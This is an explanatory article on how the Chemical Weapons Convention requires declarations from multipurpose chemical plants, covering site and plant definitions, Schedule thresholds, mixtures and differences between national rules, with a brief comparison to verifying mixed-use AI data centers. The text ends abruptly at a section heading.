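# Chemical Weapons Convention declarations of multipurpose chemical plants, and what they suggest for mixed-use data centers

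## Why does a ban on chemical weapons require ordinary chemical plants to file declarations?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an international treaty that bans its member states from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect on 29 April 1997. It now has 193 member states, home to about 98 per cent of the world's people, according to Chemistry in Australia's *Closing Pandora's box*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the treaty, and its staff, the Technical Secretariat, carry out the inspections. Inspectors visit old arsenals and the facilities that destroy the weapons, as well as commercial plants that make pesticides, plastics, dyes or medicines.

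Most of the companies that file declarations have no connection with weapons. The treaty covers them because of how it defines a chemical weapon and how chemical plants work.

### A ban on purposes

Arms control treaties usually define the weapons they ban by features an inspector can check, such as a missile's range. Chemical weapons are hard to define this way, as Ralf Trapp, then a planning officer at the OPCW, explains in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006). Toxicity, the most obvious test, doesn't separate weapons from industrial chemicals. Armies have used chlorine and phosgene as weapons, but the chemical industry also uses both every day as starting materials for other products.

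So the negotiators based the ban on what a chemical is intended for. Article II of the treaty, in the copy kept by the nonprofit NTI, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This rule is usually called the general purpose criterion. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), from the last summer of the talks, already listed the permitted purposes: industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement.

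Thiodiglycol has many civilian uses. OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014) reports that it carries dye into textiles, softens fabric, and goes into inks, cosmetics, plastics, lubricants and anti-arthritic drugs. It is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent known as mustard gas. A drum of thiodiglycol in an ink maker's storeroom is an ordinary raw material, but an identical drum that a government has bought to make mustard is already a chemical weapon, because the treaty treats each component of a weapon as a weapon in its own right.

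Anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, so Article II also requires the type and quantity of the chemical to fit that purpose. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the principle of consistency. An ink maker that uses two drums of a chemical a month but keeps two hundred would have to explain the excess.

Defining the weapon this way has the advantage of covering compounds that nobody had published, or even invented, when diplomats drafted the treaty. Trapp notes that they did worry about secret work on new agents. But the definition makes verification harder, because an inspector cannot see a purpose. A laboratory can establish that the drum holds thiodiglycol and how pure it is, but not whether the owner intends to make ink or mustard agent.

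Earlier arms control agreements mostly limited deployed weapons and left factories alone. A 1993 paper by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, calls the CWC a fundamental change from this approach (The Black Vault hosts a copy). Chemical weapons production is hard to detect by reconnaissance satellite, so the treaty requires inspections inside commercial plants to a degree that no earlier agreement had.

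Inspecting a plant from the inside helps, but only to a degree. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation* lists signs that might reveal a weapons programme, including a plant's design and layout, munitions tests, and traces of agents, their precursors or their breakdown products. Traces of mustard would be alarming at any dye works, but traces of thiodiglycol would be normal at one that uses it. A declaration tells inspectors beforehand what the plant is supposed to be making and in what amounts, which they need to know to distinguish normal findings from suspicious ones.

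### Plants that change products

The task is harder because some plants make more than one product. A dedicated plant, such as a large ammonia works, runs the same process around the clock for years. But makers of dyes, drugs and pesticides sell many products in modest amounts, so they often use multipurpose plants. These use the same equipment to make different products at different times, usually in batches.

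The main piece of equipment in such a plant is a stirred vessel with a jacket for heating and cooling. Operators load the raw materials, hold the mixture at the required temperature until the reaction finishes, and then send the contents to a filter, a still or a dryer. They repeat this until they have filled the order. To switch products, the crew drain and wash the vessel, test for residues of the old product, reconnect the pipes or hoses to link the equipment in the order the next process needs, and load new ingredients. The company loses some production time but doesn't put up a new building, and the change isn't visible from outside the plant.

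What such a plant made in March is therefore weak evidence of what it is making in July. This flexibility worries arms controllers. According to an assessment published by the National Academies Press, some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals could switch to weapons production easily and quickly because they have multipurpose equipment and flexible piping. If that is right, a list of dangerous products cannot be the only basis for deciding who has to report.

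### Three lists, and the plants outside them

The treaty starts with three lists of chemicals, called Schedules, which sort them by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to a US rule reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no civilian use. Under the treaty criteria printed in OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a chemical's past development, production or use as a weapon counts towards listing it there. Schedule 1 includes sulfur mustard and ricin, the poison in castor beans. Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make polyurethane and polycarbonate plastics, and hydrogen cyanide, which is used to make nylon. A single weapon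 can involve chemicals from all three schedules. A chart in OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) links mustard on Schedule 1 with thiodiglycol on Schedule 2 and a common industrial chemical on Schedule 3.

The fourth category covers discrete organic chemicals (DOCs), which here means, broadly, identifiable carbon compounds that are on none of the three Schedules. The treaty singles out those that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, known as PSF chemicals. A site that makes enough of these unlisted compounds counts as an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms that face inspection, gives these sites' "versatile production capabilities" as the reason for including them.

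| Category | Type of chemical | What triggers a plant's declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and close precursors with little or no civilian use | Producing the chemical for a permitted purpose |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | Producing, processing or consuming the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Weapons-relevant chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Producing the chemical |
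| Other chemical production facilities | Organic chemicals on none of the Schedules | Producing such chemicals by synthesis |

The verbs in the last column have fixed meanings, which the Conference on Disarmament's draft already defined. Producing a chemical means forming it by a reaction. Processing it means putting it through a physical step, such as blending or purifying, that doesn't turn it into another chemical. Consuming it means converting it into another chemical by a reaction. A company that makes thiodiglycol, one that blends it into ink and one that reacts it into a plastic may therefore all have to file declarations if the amounts are large enough. For phosgene, the duty to declare applies only to producers.

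The Schedules determine who reports, but the ban covers more chemicals than they list. Chlorine, for example, is not on any Schedule, and it is not an organic chemical either because it contains no carbon, so a plant that makes only chlorine declares nothing. Chlorine intended as a weapon is still a chemical weapon. States can add chemicals to the Schedules or remove them without reopening the ban, through a simpler procedure than a full amendment of the treaty.

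### From the company to The Hague

The treaty binds states rather than companies, so each member state writes the duties into its own law and sets up a National Authority, the government office that collects declarations from companies and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague every year. The United Kingdom's National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and gets its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The OPCW selects some of the declared sites for inspection. British officials escort the inspectors at UK sites, and the inspectors check whether the declaration is accurate and whether the work on site is consistent with the treaty.

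Before any of this can happen, the National Authority has to find the companies. Australia's office has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995 and identified about 150 with something relevant to the treaty. Many of the others presumably didn't know whether the rules applied to them. A firm that buys a solvent for its ink has little reason to suspect that the solvent appears in an arms control treaty. To help companies, Singapore Customs (2025) provides a guide listing the kinds of goods that may involve scheduled chemicals, including printing ink, ballpoint-pen fluids, paints and perfumes.

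The system also relies to a considerable degree on states reporting honestly and intending to comply, as Trapp acknowledges. Routine inspections cover the sites that governments have declared. For an undeclared site, any member state can request a challenge inspection, at short notice and anywhere in another member's territory, but according to the UK guide, no state has ever done so.

### Why industry agreed

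Chemical companies could have fought these requirements, and for some years they were divided. Governments had separated chemical from biological weapons in negotiations at the end of the 1960s and banned biological weapons first, in a treaty that lacked effective verification. The talks on chemical weapons dragged on, and by the 1980s they were stuck on technical problems. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, one problem that only industry could really help solve was how to separate the chemicals that matter for weapons from those in legitimate use.

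Companies also contributed to the spread of chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported in 1989 that this spread over the previous decade was linked to private sales, often outside government control, and that European firms were linked to Libya's attempts to acquire such weapons. Iran and Iraq were accused of using chemical weapons against each other in their eight-year war.

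To break the deadlock, Australia held a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989, where representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, told the newspaper that the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, judges that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' later ratification of the treaty.

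Trapp describes industry as a firm supporter of the treaty that insisted it be sound, protect commercial secrets and trade, and spare companies the bad publicity of being associated with chemical weapons. The final text meets some of these demands by requiring the OPCW to verify in the least intrusive manner possible and to protect the confidential information it receives. Trapp says less about the companies' motives, but plausibly, companies already under suspicion preferred inspections with agreed limits to export scandals and whatever controls might follow. Developing countries hoped that membership would give them easier access to chemicals, equipment and expertise.

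### The interest from AI governance

Writers on AI governance study this system because data centers, like multipurpose chemical plants, use the same equipment for many purposes. An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-center GPU, built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A mixed-use data center is one in which AI accelerators share the site with other computing, often for several customers. The same accelerators may train a large model one month and run a weather simulation or a shop's chatbot the next, and the change is no more visible from outside than a batch plant's switch from one dye to another. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied the OPCW alongside nuclear, biological and export-control arrangements because AI, like chemistry, has both civilian and dangerous uses. They conclude that an international agreement on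 AI would probably need effective verification, and that its designers, like the chemical negotiators, would have to balance openness to inspectors against the protection of company and state secrets. No treaty currently requires data centers to be declared as the CWC requires for chemical plants.

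## What exactly is declared: the site, the plant or the equipment?

A large chemical works may have thirty buildings and several hundred vessels, one of which makes thiodiglycol for part of the year. Under the CWC, the government reports to the OPCW on the whole works and on the building that contains this vessel, in different amounts of detail, but not on the vessel itself.

Part I of the Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's detailed rules on declarations and inspections, defines these levels. A plant site, also called a works or factory, is the "local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control, together with their shared infrastructure. A plant, also called a workshop or production facility, is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building that contains one or more units and has its own supporting facilities. A unit, also called a process unit,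 is the combination of equipment, including the vessels and their set-up, needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.

OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), revised in 2022, repeats these definitions and adds advice for National Authorities on how to apply them. The advice isn't binding, so practice can differ between countries.

### From the works down to the vessel

"Local integration" means, roughly, that the plants are in one place and operate as one establishment. The definition sets no maximum distance between them and doesn't mention a fence. It allows for intermediate administrative levels, so plants can still form a single site if, for example, a department head runs four of them and reports to the works manager.

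The common infrastructure includes offices, repair shops, a medical centre, utilities, a central analytical laboratory, research laboratories, central waste treatment and warehouses. All of these belong to the plant site, even those where no listed chemical is ever present.

A plant has smaller versions of many of the same things: a first-aid post, a control laboratory, tanks for its own raw materials and products, and records of the declared chemicals that come in and go out. A building with its own tanks, laboratory and batch records is therefore probably a plant, while a row of reactors that depends on the tanks and laboratory of the surrounding hall is probably a set of units. Under the definition, a plant need only be "relatively" self-contained, which is sensible because few workshops on a big site generate their own steam.

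People often confuse plants with units. The OPCW lists this among the most common problems in declarations of "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), where the state must report how many plants a site has. What a company calls Plant 3 may be a unit under the treaty. The OPCW's rule of thumb is that a building with several equipment set-ups is one plant with several units, though one plant can extend over several connected buildings.

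There is a good reason not to declare units, at least for multipurpose plants. The treaty defines a unit by the chemical it handles. When workers at a batch plant reconnect the hoses for a new product, they arguably create a new unit out of old vessels, so a list of units would go out of date at every changeover even though the building stays the same.

### What a Schedule 2 declaration contains

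Schedule 2 declarations show most clearly how the treaty divides information between the levels. The table is based on Part VII of the Verification Annex, as printed in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Level | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| Plant site | Name, owner or operating company, address and precise location, number of declared Schedule 3 plants on the site |
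| Plant | Name, owner or operating company, building number, main activities, whether it produces, processes or consumes the chemical, whether it is dedicated or multipurpose, any other use of the chemical such as storage, production capacity for each Schedule 2 chemical |
| Unit | Nothing separately |
| Each Schedule 2 chemical | Name, amounts the whole site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and the purposes |

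Declarations give the capacity of each plant, but actual amounts only for the site as a whole. A declaration might therefore show that Building 12 could make 400 tonnes of a chemical in a year and that the site made 60. If Building 15 made some of it too, the declaration wouldn't show how much each building made.

Companies report capacity as the plant's output under the best conditions, as shown in a test run, or as a calculated figure if they have no such test. Because a multipurpose plant spends only part of the year on the listed chemical, the OPCW tells companies to assume that the plant makes nothing else for twelve months. If a plant makes thiodiglycol in February and March and dye ingredients for the rest of the year, the company reports how much thiodiglycol it could make in a full year. If the plant makes two Schedule 2 chemicals, the company makes the same assumption for each,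 so the two capacities may add up to more than the plant could produce in a year. The declared capacity is roughly how much the equipment could make if someone turned all of it over to one chemical, not a forecast of what the plant will make.

States don't all draw the line between dedicated and multipurpose plants in the same way. The OPCW counts a plant as multipurpose if it carries out activities that don't involve the declared Schedule 2 chemical. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), instead defines a multipurpose plant as one designed so that the operator can rearrange equipment and piping for different processes. A plant with flexible piping that has made only thiodiglycol for five years seems to count as dedicated under the OPCW's wording, but it fits the Indian description of a multipurpose plant. Negotiators cared about such plants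 because they worried about rapid conversion. The Indian wording is closer to that concern, but an inspector can check the OPCW's version more easily from production records.

Other governments see only part of what is declared. Any member state can ask the OPCW for the list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their names, locations, main activities and the chemicals involved. Under Part VII, this list does not include capacities, amounts, building numbers or whether a plant is dedicated or multipurpose.

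### Who has operational control?

"One operational control" is the hardest element of the plant site definition to apply, and the treaty doesn't define it. The US Commerce Department office that collects declarations explained its reading in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006). It said that operational control isn't necessarily the same as ownership, and that on a large complex it may follow business or market groups, such as a "Worldwide Urethane Group". Companies can look at their own organisational structure to find the right level.

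On this reading, one company could have two or more plant sites inside a single fence, each run by a different business group. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty's definition, which allows a plant site to include intermediate administrative levels. If the urethane group is a layer between the plants and a works manager who runs everything, the complex is one site. If the group's managers answer to a head office elsewhere and nobody at the complex is in charge of all of it, there are probably several sites. Under the American advice, the answer depends a good deal on how the company interprets its own organisation chart.

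The Bureau of Industry and Security requires operational control to cover a site's plants, but not necessarily the services that support them. A boiler house inside the fence can count as part of a plant site even if the site's managers don't control it.

Owners and operators can also be different companies. The OPCW's form has a single line for the site, where the state enters the owner or, if another company runs the site, the operator. If the state runs the site, it enters the ministry or agency in charge. But the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) for Schedule 3 sites have separate entries for the owner and operator of the site and the owner and operator of the plant, to be filled in where they differ.

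The plant entries matter most when a contractor runs one building on another operator's site. The British notes treat this as an ordinary possibility, giving subcontractors and subsidiaries as examples. In its advice on Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW expects the plant and the site to have the same operator. If they don't, it asks the state to explain why it hasn't declared the plant as part of a separate site. The OPCW thus treats a second operator as a sign that the site boundary may be wrong. The two documents cover different Schedules but use the same definition of a site.

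The boundary also determines who is responsible for the figures. In the UK, the person who signs must be able to verify the information and have authority to sign for the company. It is a criminal offence to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. If the contractor's building is a separate site, the contractor signs. If it is part of the larger site, whoever signs for that site must get the contractor's production figures and be able to verify them.

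### Parks, roads and sales

Industrial parks are a common test of the definition. Suppose three unrelated companies have plants inside one fence, and a fourth company runs the park, sells them steam and treats their waste. Neither NACWC's guidelines nor the OPCW's advice on the Schedule 2 site form covers this case, so the answer has to come from the definition itself. Because none of the three companies controls the others' plants, there are three plant sites, regardless of what they share.

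The shared services are harder to assign to a site. The treaty lists utilities and central waste treatment as common infrastructure, and on the American reading a site can include services that its managers don't control. The steam plant might then belong to all three sites, or to none. This hardly matters for steam, because nobody has to declare it.

Waste treatment can matter more. Suppose one of the companies makes thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, and sends residues to the park's treatment works, which destroys them in a chemical reaction. Member states agreed in 1997 that destroying a Schedule 2 chemical in this way counts as consumption, which the plant site must declare if the yearly amount is large enough and the residues are concentrated enough. If the treatment works is part of the company's own site, the company declares the consumption. If it is a separate site, the park operator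 declares it, even though its business is waste and it may never have considered itself part of the chemical industry, and the company's declaration shows a transfer to another destination.

Similarly, a company that pipes a Schedule 2 chemical to its own plant next door reports use on site, but one that pipes it to another company's plant reports a sale or transfer to other industry, even if the pipe and the chemical are identical.

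The opposite problem arises when one company owns two works with a public road between them. The definition doesn't mention roads. The works look like one site if one manager runs both and they share a laboratory, repair shops and a steam main under the road, but like two if each has its own manager and services, even with the same owner. The OPCW expects some companies to have several sites in one country and suggests adding the location to the company's name to tell them apart. The UK government allows only one site per declaration, so a British company has to decide whether it has one site or two before it fills in the form. An American company might decide by business group, and could reach a different answer for the same pair of works.

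The OPCW asks the state to assign each site a code and use it every year. In India, the Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals assigns the code, and companies leave that field blank. The OPCW recommends that a site keep its code when it is sold. The new owner's name can wait until the next regular declaration. If the code changes, the state should give the old one and explain the change in writing. It should also explain any changes that follow from a merger or demerger.

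An old site declared under a new code would look like a new site, and a newly declared Schedule 2 site that handles enough to qualify for inspection must receive its first visit within a year. Inspectors could therefore make an initial visit to a place they already knew. The OPCW's advice on codes doesn't settle which half of a divided site should keep the old code. Presumably the half with the declared plant should keep it, but both halves may have declared plants.

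### What moving the boundary changes

The definition of a site mainly affects which amounts are added together. An example in the UK government's notes has three plants on one site that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical. The total of 40 tonnes is above the 30-tonne threshold, so the company has to declare all three plants. Suppose the company then sells the third plant to a firm that runs it independently. There are now two sites, one making 25 tonnes and the other 15. Under the British method neither has to declare anything, even though the same vessels still make 40 tonnes in total on the same land.

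A company could in principle divide a works between operators to stay out of the declaration system, but the new operator would need real control of its plant. For most firms, reorganising the business just to avoid an annual form seems not worth the trouble. It would make more sense for a company with something to hide, though such a company would probably not rely on the definition of a plant site alone.

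A wider boundary usually brings more into the declaration. The treaty exempts a site from the OCPF declaration if it makes only hydrocarbons, which are compounds of just carbon and hydrogen. The exemption applies to whole sites, not individual plants, as the OPCW has had to remind some National Authorities. If a petrochemical works makes thousands of tonnes of benzene and has a small acetone plant, the site loses its exemption because acetone also contains oxygen, and the benzene also counts towards the site's total. If the acetone plant were a separate site, the benzene works would remain exempt, and the acetone plant would have to be declared only if it made enough on its own.

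The boundary between plants also matters, though less. Suppose a company makes a Schedule 2 chemical in one building and distils it to purify it. If the still is in the same plant, the distillation counts as part of production and the company doesn't report it separately. If the still is in another plant, it counts as processing, so the same batch appears under both headings. The second plant may then become declarable because of work the company wouldn't have reported separately in the first.

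Under Part VII, a routine Schedule 2 inspection of a site focuses on its declared plants, but the team can ask to see other parts of the site under agreed limits. That provision doesn't cover a neighbouring building that belongs to a different site, however close it is. Each Schedule 2 site can receive at most two such inspections in a calendar year, each lasting up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. A company that declares a large complex as one site therefore opens more ground to a single visit, but the inspectors get no extra time to cover it. If the company declared the same complex as two qualifying sites, it could receive up to four visits a year.

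### One site under several regimes

A multipurpose plant can easily fall into more than one of the treaty's categories, and the OPCW calls such a plant a mixed plant. It may make a Schedule 2 chemical and an unlisted organic chemical in the same equipment at different times of year, or side by side on separate lines. A mixed plant site contains either a mixed plant or plants in different categories.

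Member states agreed in 1997 that a state declares a site under every category that applies, so nobody has to decide what the site is mainly for. A site that earns nearly all its money from dyes and a little from thiodiglycol still needs a full Schedule 2 declaration if its thiodiglycol passes the threshold.

Suppose Building 4 of such a works makes thiodiglycol from January to March and a sulfur-containing dye ingredient, which is on no Schedule, for the rest of the year. Building 7 makes phosgene. If all the amounts are above the thresholds, the state files three declarations for the works. The Schedule 2 declaration identifies Building 4, marks it as multipurpose and gives its capacity for thiodiglycol. Its site page also records that the works has one declared Schedule 3 plant. The Schedule 3 declaration covers Building 7 and its phosgene. The OCPF declaration is a single form for the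 whole works, with broad product groups, a range for total production and the number of plants. That count includes Building 4, but the form has no place to identify the building or name the dye ingredient.

The Schedule 2 declaration does include some information about the dye work, however. The OPCW asks for product codes covering all of a mixed plant's main activities, not just those involving the listed chemical. The UK government likewise asks that the codes for a Schedule 3 plant include its unlisted products. The codes are broad, but the OPCW can learn from them what kind of work the equipment does for the rest of the year.

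Many listed chemicals take several steps to make, and an early step may produce an unlisted organic compound that the next step uses up. This doesn't make a Schedule 3 plant mixed. A small amount of a Schedule 2 chemical that forms alongside a Schedule 3 product doesn't either, but its concentration determines whether the plant counts as Schedule 2 or Schedule 3.

When several declarations cover one site, the OPCW needs to recognise it as a mixed site to select and plan inspections. It therefore strongly recommends using the same site code in every declaration or sending a table that matches the codes. British companies must also state the number of declarable Schedule 2 plants on the Schedule 3 form, and any site with such a plant must file a Schedule 2 declaration too. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) guidance uses the same definition of a site for unlisted chemicals,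 so the site boundary should be the same on each form.

The declarations also differ in timing. Before the year begins, the state has to forecast the thiodiglycol campaign in Building 4, preferably giving its timing to within three months, and the phosgene production in Building 7. It declares the dye ingredient to the OPCW only after the year has ended.

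## When must a plant declare a listed chemical that is only one of its products?

For chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 of the CWC, whether a government must declare a plant depends on how much of the chemical the plant handles in a calendar year, whatever else it makes. The government must declare a dye works that makes 50,000 tonnes of products a year if two of those tonnes are thiodiglycol, but it doesn't have to declare a small firm that makes only thiodiglycol and produces 900 kilograms a year.

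Part VII of the Verification Annex (*Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*) sets the thresholds for Schedule 2, and Part VIII (*Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*) sets those for Schedule 3. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The mixture limits in the last row come from later decisions by member states.

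| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activities that count | Producing, processing or consuming the chemical | Producing the chemical |
| The state must declare above | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of amiton or PFIB; 1 tonne of a precursor such as thiodiglycol | 30 tonnes |
| The OPCW may routinely inspect above | 10 kg of BZ; 1 tonne of amiton or PFIB; 10 tonnes of a precursor | 200 tonnes |
| Years that count | Any of the previous three, or the coming year | The previous year or the coming year |
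| Form of the figures | Actual amounts | Ranges |
| Exempt mixtures | Up to 1 per cent BZ, amiton or PFIB, with some leeway up to 10 per cent; up to 30 per cent of a precursor | Up to 30 per cent |

A plant must declare only if it exceeds these amounts, so one that makes exactly a tonne of thiodiglycol does not have to declare it. Schedule 2 presumably has three thresholds because its chemicals differ so much in potency. BZ is an incapacitating agent, amiton a highly toxic pesticide and PFIB a poisonous gas. The other entries are precursors.

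### Why share of output doesn't count

A test based on quantity makes more sense than one based on share of output, because the risk of diversion depends on how much of the chemical there is to divert. If the treaty exempted any listed chemical that made up less than 1 per cent of a site's output, the dye works could make almost 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year without declaring it, nearly fifty times the amount at which inspections now begin. The small firm, however, would have to declare its 900 kilograms.

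A chemical's share of a site's output would also be awkward to calculate, because the state would need the site's total output, which a Schedule 2 declaration doesn't include. Multipurpose plants change their product mix from year to year, so a site could pass a share-based test one year and fail it the next with the same amount of thiodiglycol.

The activity matters as well as the quantity. Importing, exporting or storing a chemical doesn't require a plant declaration, and member states decided in 1997 that repackaging doesn't either. A trader who keeps 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a warehouse therefore has no plant to declare, but an ink maker that blends two tonnes of it has processed it, so the state must declare the site.

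When a plant recovers what is left of a chemical and feeds it back into the process, the OPCW counts the initial amount plus whatever the plant adds during the year to replace losses. A plant that starts with 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol and adds 300 has consumed 1.1 tonnes, however many times it reuses the chemical.

### Time windows, deadlines and changes of plan

The state must declare a Schedule 2 site if a plant there exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or is expected to in the coming one. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the coming year count. Part VII gives no reason for the longer Schedule 2 window, but that window suits multipurpose plants, which may make a product once and not again until the next large order.

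The state sends a forecast for each year at least 60 days before it begins (by early November) and a report within 90 days of its end (by about 31 March). A state that joins the treaty has 30 days to file its initial declarations, which for Schedule 2 sites give the amounts for each of the three previous years.

Companies that make chemicals to order often don't know in November what they will be making in June. If a company decides on a thiodiglycol campaign that wasn't in the forecast, the state has to declare it at least five days before it begins. Member states decided in 1997 that the same notice is required when a plant takes up a second listed chemical, when a site starts to process a Schedule 2 chemical that it had only planned to produce, and when a Schedule 2 forecast increases by any amount, even from 3 tonnes to 3.5. Moving a campaign from February to August also requires notice,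 because the forecast gives its timing to within about three months. For Schedule 3, an increase requires notice only if it takes the site into a higher range or past a threshold. Canceling a campaign or making less than forecast doesn't require notice.

Companies have to report earlier than National Authorities, which need time to pass the information on. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) sets the companies' deadline at ten days before the activity begins. *Part 714*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's Schedule 3 rule, sets it at 15 days. The US rule requires no notice if only the purpose of production changes, although the 1997 decision covers that case.

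The OPCW says that many of these notices arrive late and that it often learns of the extra activity only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection. This is a particular problem with multipurpose plants, because an unplanned campaign may last only a few weeks and the plant may have made several other products by the following March.

Errors can also leave the OPCW unable to tell whether a site has passed the inspection threshold. It then asks the state for clarification and sends a reminder after 60 days. If the state hasn't replied after 90 days, the OPCW informs its Executive Council, a rotating group of member states.

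### Purposes and customers

A Schedule 2 declaration covers how much of the chemical the site handled and what the chemical was for. If the site used the chemical itself, the state reports the type of product. If the company sold or transferred it within the country, the state reports whether it went to other industry, a trader or some other destination, and the final product if the company knows it. For direct exports, the state lists the countries.

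The OPCW might therefore learn that a factory sold its thiodiglycol to other industry for dyes, but not who bought it. Some governments collect the names for their own use. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) requires each company to name the British firms that supplied it with Schedule 2 chemicals and those it supplied. The stated aim is to make sure the National Authority knows of every company with activities to declare. If a thiodiglycol maker names an ink firm that is new to officials, the officials can contact that firm.

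Schedule 3 declarations contain less information. The state reports production of each chemical in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or over 100,000. It also gives the purpose of production, for which the UK government offers three choices: immediate use in another process, storage for use on site, or transfer to other industries. Inspections begin at 200 tonnes, where the lowest range ends, so the OPCW can tell from the range whether it may inspect a site, but not whether the site makes 210 tonnes or 990.

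### Mixtures and intermediates

Under the treaty, states generally don't have to declare mixtures that contain a low concentration of a listed chemical, but the negotiators left the definition of "low" to later guidelines. In May 2000, member states agreed to exempt mixtures that contain 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or Schedule 2 precursor. They didn't agree on limits for BZ, amiton and PFIB until December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect. Mixtures with 1 per cent or less of these chemicals are exempt. Those with between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt if the annual amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kilograms for BZ and a tonne for the other two.

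If a mixture is above the limit, only the listed chemical in it counts towards the thresholds. A plant that makes 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40 per cent triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, has made 40 tonnes of triethanolamine.

A company can't avoid the rules by diluting the chemical at the end. The UK government applies the concentration limit at any point in the operation, and the OPCW counts dilution as processing. An ink maker that buys pure thiodiglycol and blends it down to 10 per cent therefore has to count all of it, while one that buys it already diluted to 20 per cent has nothing to count.

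Not every state uses the agreed limits. In April 2026, BIS still had a much higher one for Schedule 3, counting a mixture only if the listed chemical made up at least 80 per cent of it. If a plant makes 500 tonnes a year of a mixture that is half triethanolamine, this counts as 250 tonnes in Britain, enough for a declaration and an inspection, but in the United States the company declares nothing. The OPCW should at least know about such differences, because states enter the limits they apply on the cover form for their annual declarations.

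A plant may make a listed chemical in one vessel and pipe it straight into the next, where it reacts to form something else. Member states decided in 2004 that this counts as production if the chemical is stable enough to isolate, even if the plant never does so in normal operation. The same rule applies to by-products and waste. The UK government gives the example of phosgene that a plant destroys in a scrubber, a device for cleaning waste gas.

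This rule seems reasonable, since someone who wanted a stable intermediate might only need to change the piping to draw it off. But it creates some work for companies, because they may never have measured the amount. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the OPCW accepts a theoretical calculation. BIS exempts what it calls transient intermediates, presumably compounds that don't last long enough to be isolated.

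### One plant or the whole site?

The UK government adds up a site's production, so three plants at one British site that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical need a declaration. The same plants wouldn't need one in the United States, because BIS tells companies to leave out any plant that didn't make more than 30 tonnes by itself.

Both governments apply the same sentence of Part VIII, which requires declarations for sites that "comprise one or more plants which produced" more than 30 tonnes. This wording could mean that the plants together made more than 30 tonnes, or that at least one of them did.

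The American reading fits the rest of the treaty better. Part VIII also requires details of each plant that meets this description, which implies that the test applies to individual plants. The treaty uses the same wording for unlisted chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and there the OPCW defines the relevant plant as one that made more than 30 tonnes. The negotiators specified a site-wide total where they wanted one, as in the inspection threshold, which covers sites that produced more than 200 tonnes "aggregate".

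So the treaty requires a declaration only if at least one plant makes more than 30 tonnes of the chemical. The British rule is stricter. Nothing in Part VIII prevents a government from asking its companies to declare more, and British companies have to comply because the guidance comes with a legally binding notice. The OPCW's summary of the thresholds refers to "a plant or plant(s)", which doesn't settle the question.

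If eight plants on a site each make 28 tonnes, the British method requires the company to declare the site's total of 224 tonnes, and the OPCW may inspect it, while the American method requires no declaration. If one plant makes 190 tonnes and another makes 20, an American company reports only the 190, which leaves the site just below the inspection threshold, but a British company reports 210. The treaty is less clear about this second case because it refers to the site's aggregate production of a chemical "above the declaration threshold", which could describe either the chemical or the plants that make it.

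For Schedule 2, Part VII uses the plant-by-plant wording for both thresholds. If two plants on a site each process 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the state has to declare the site, but the OPCW can't inspect it because neither plant exceeds 10 tonnes. The declaration would give only the site's total of 12 tonnes, so the site would appear to exceed the inspection threshold. The OPCW asks states to point out such cases when they file. The UK government again goes by the site total and tells companies that the OPCW may inspect such a site.

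### A plant that makes thiodiglycol once

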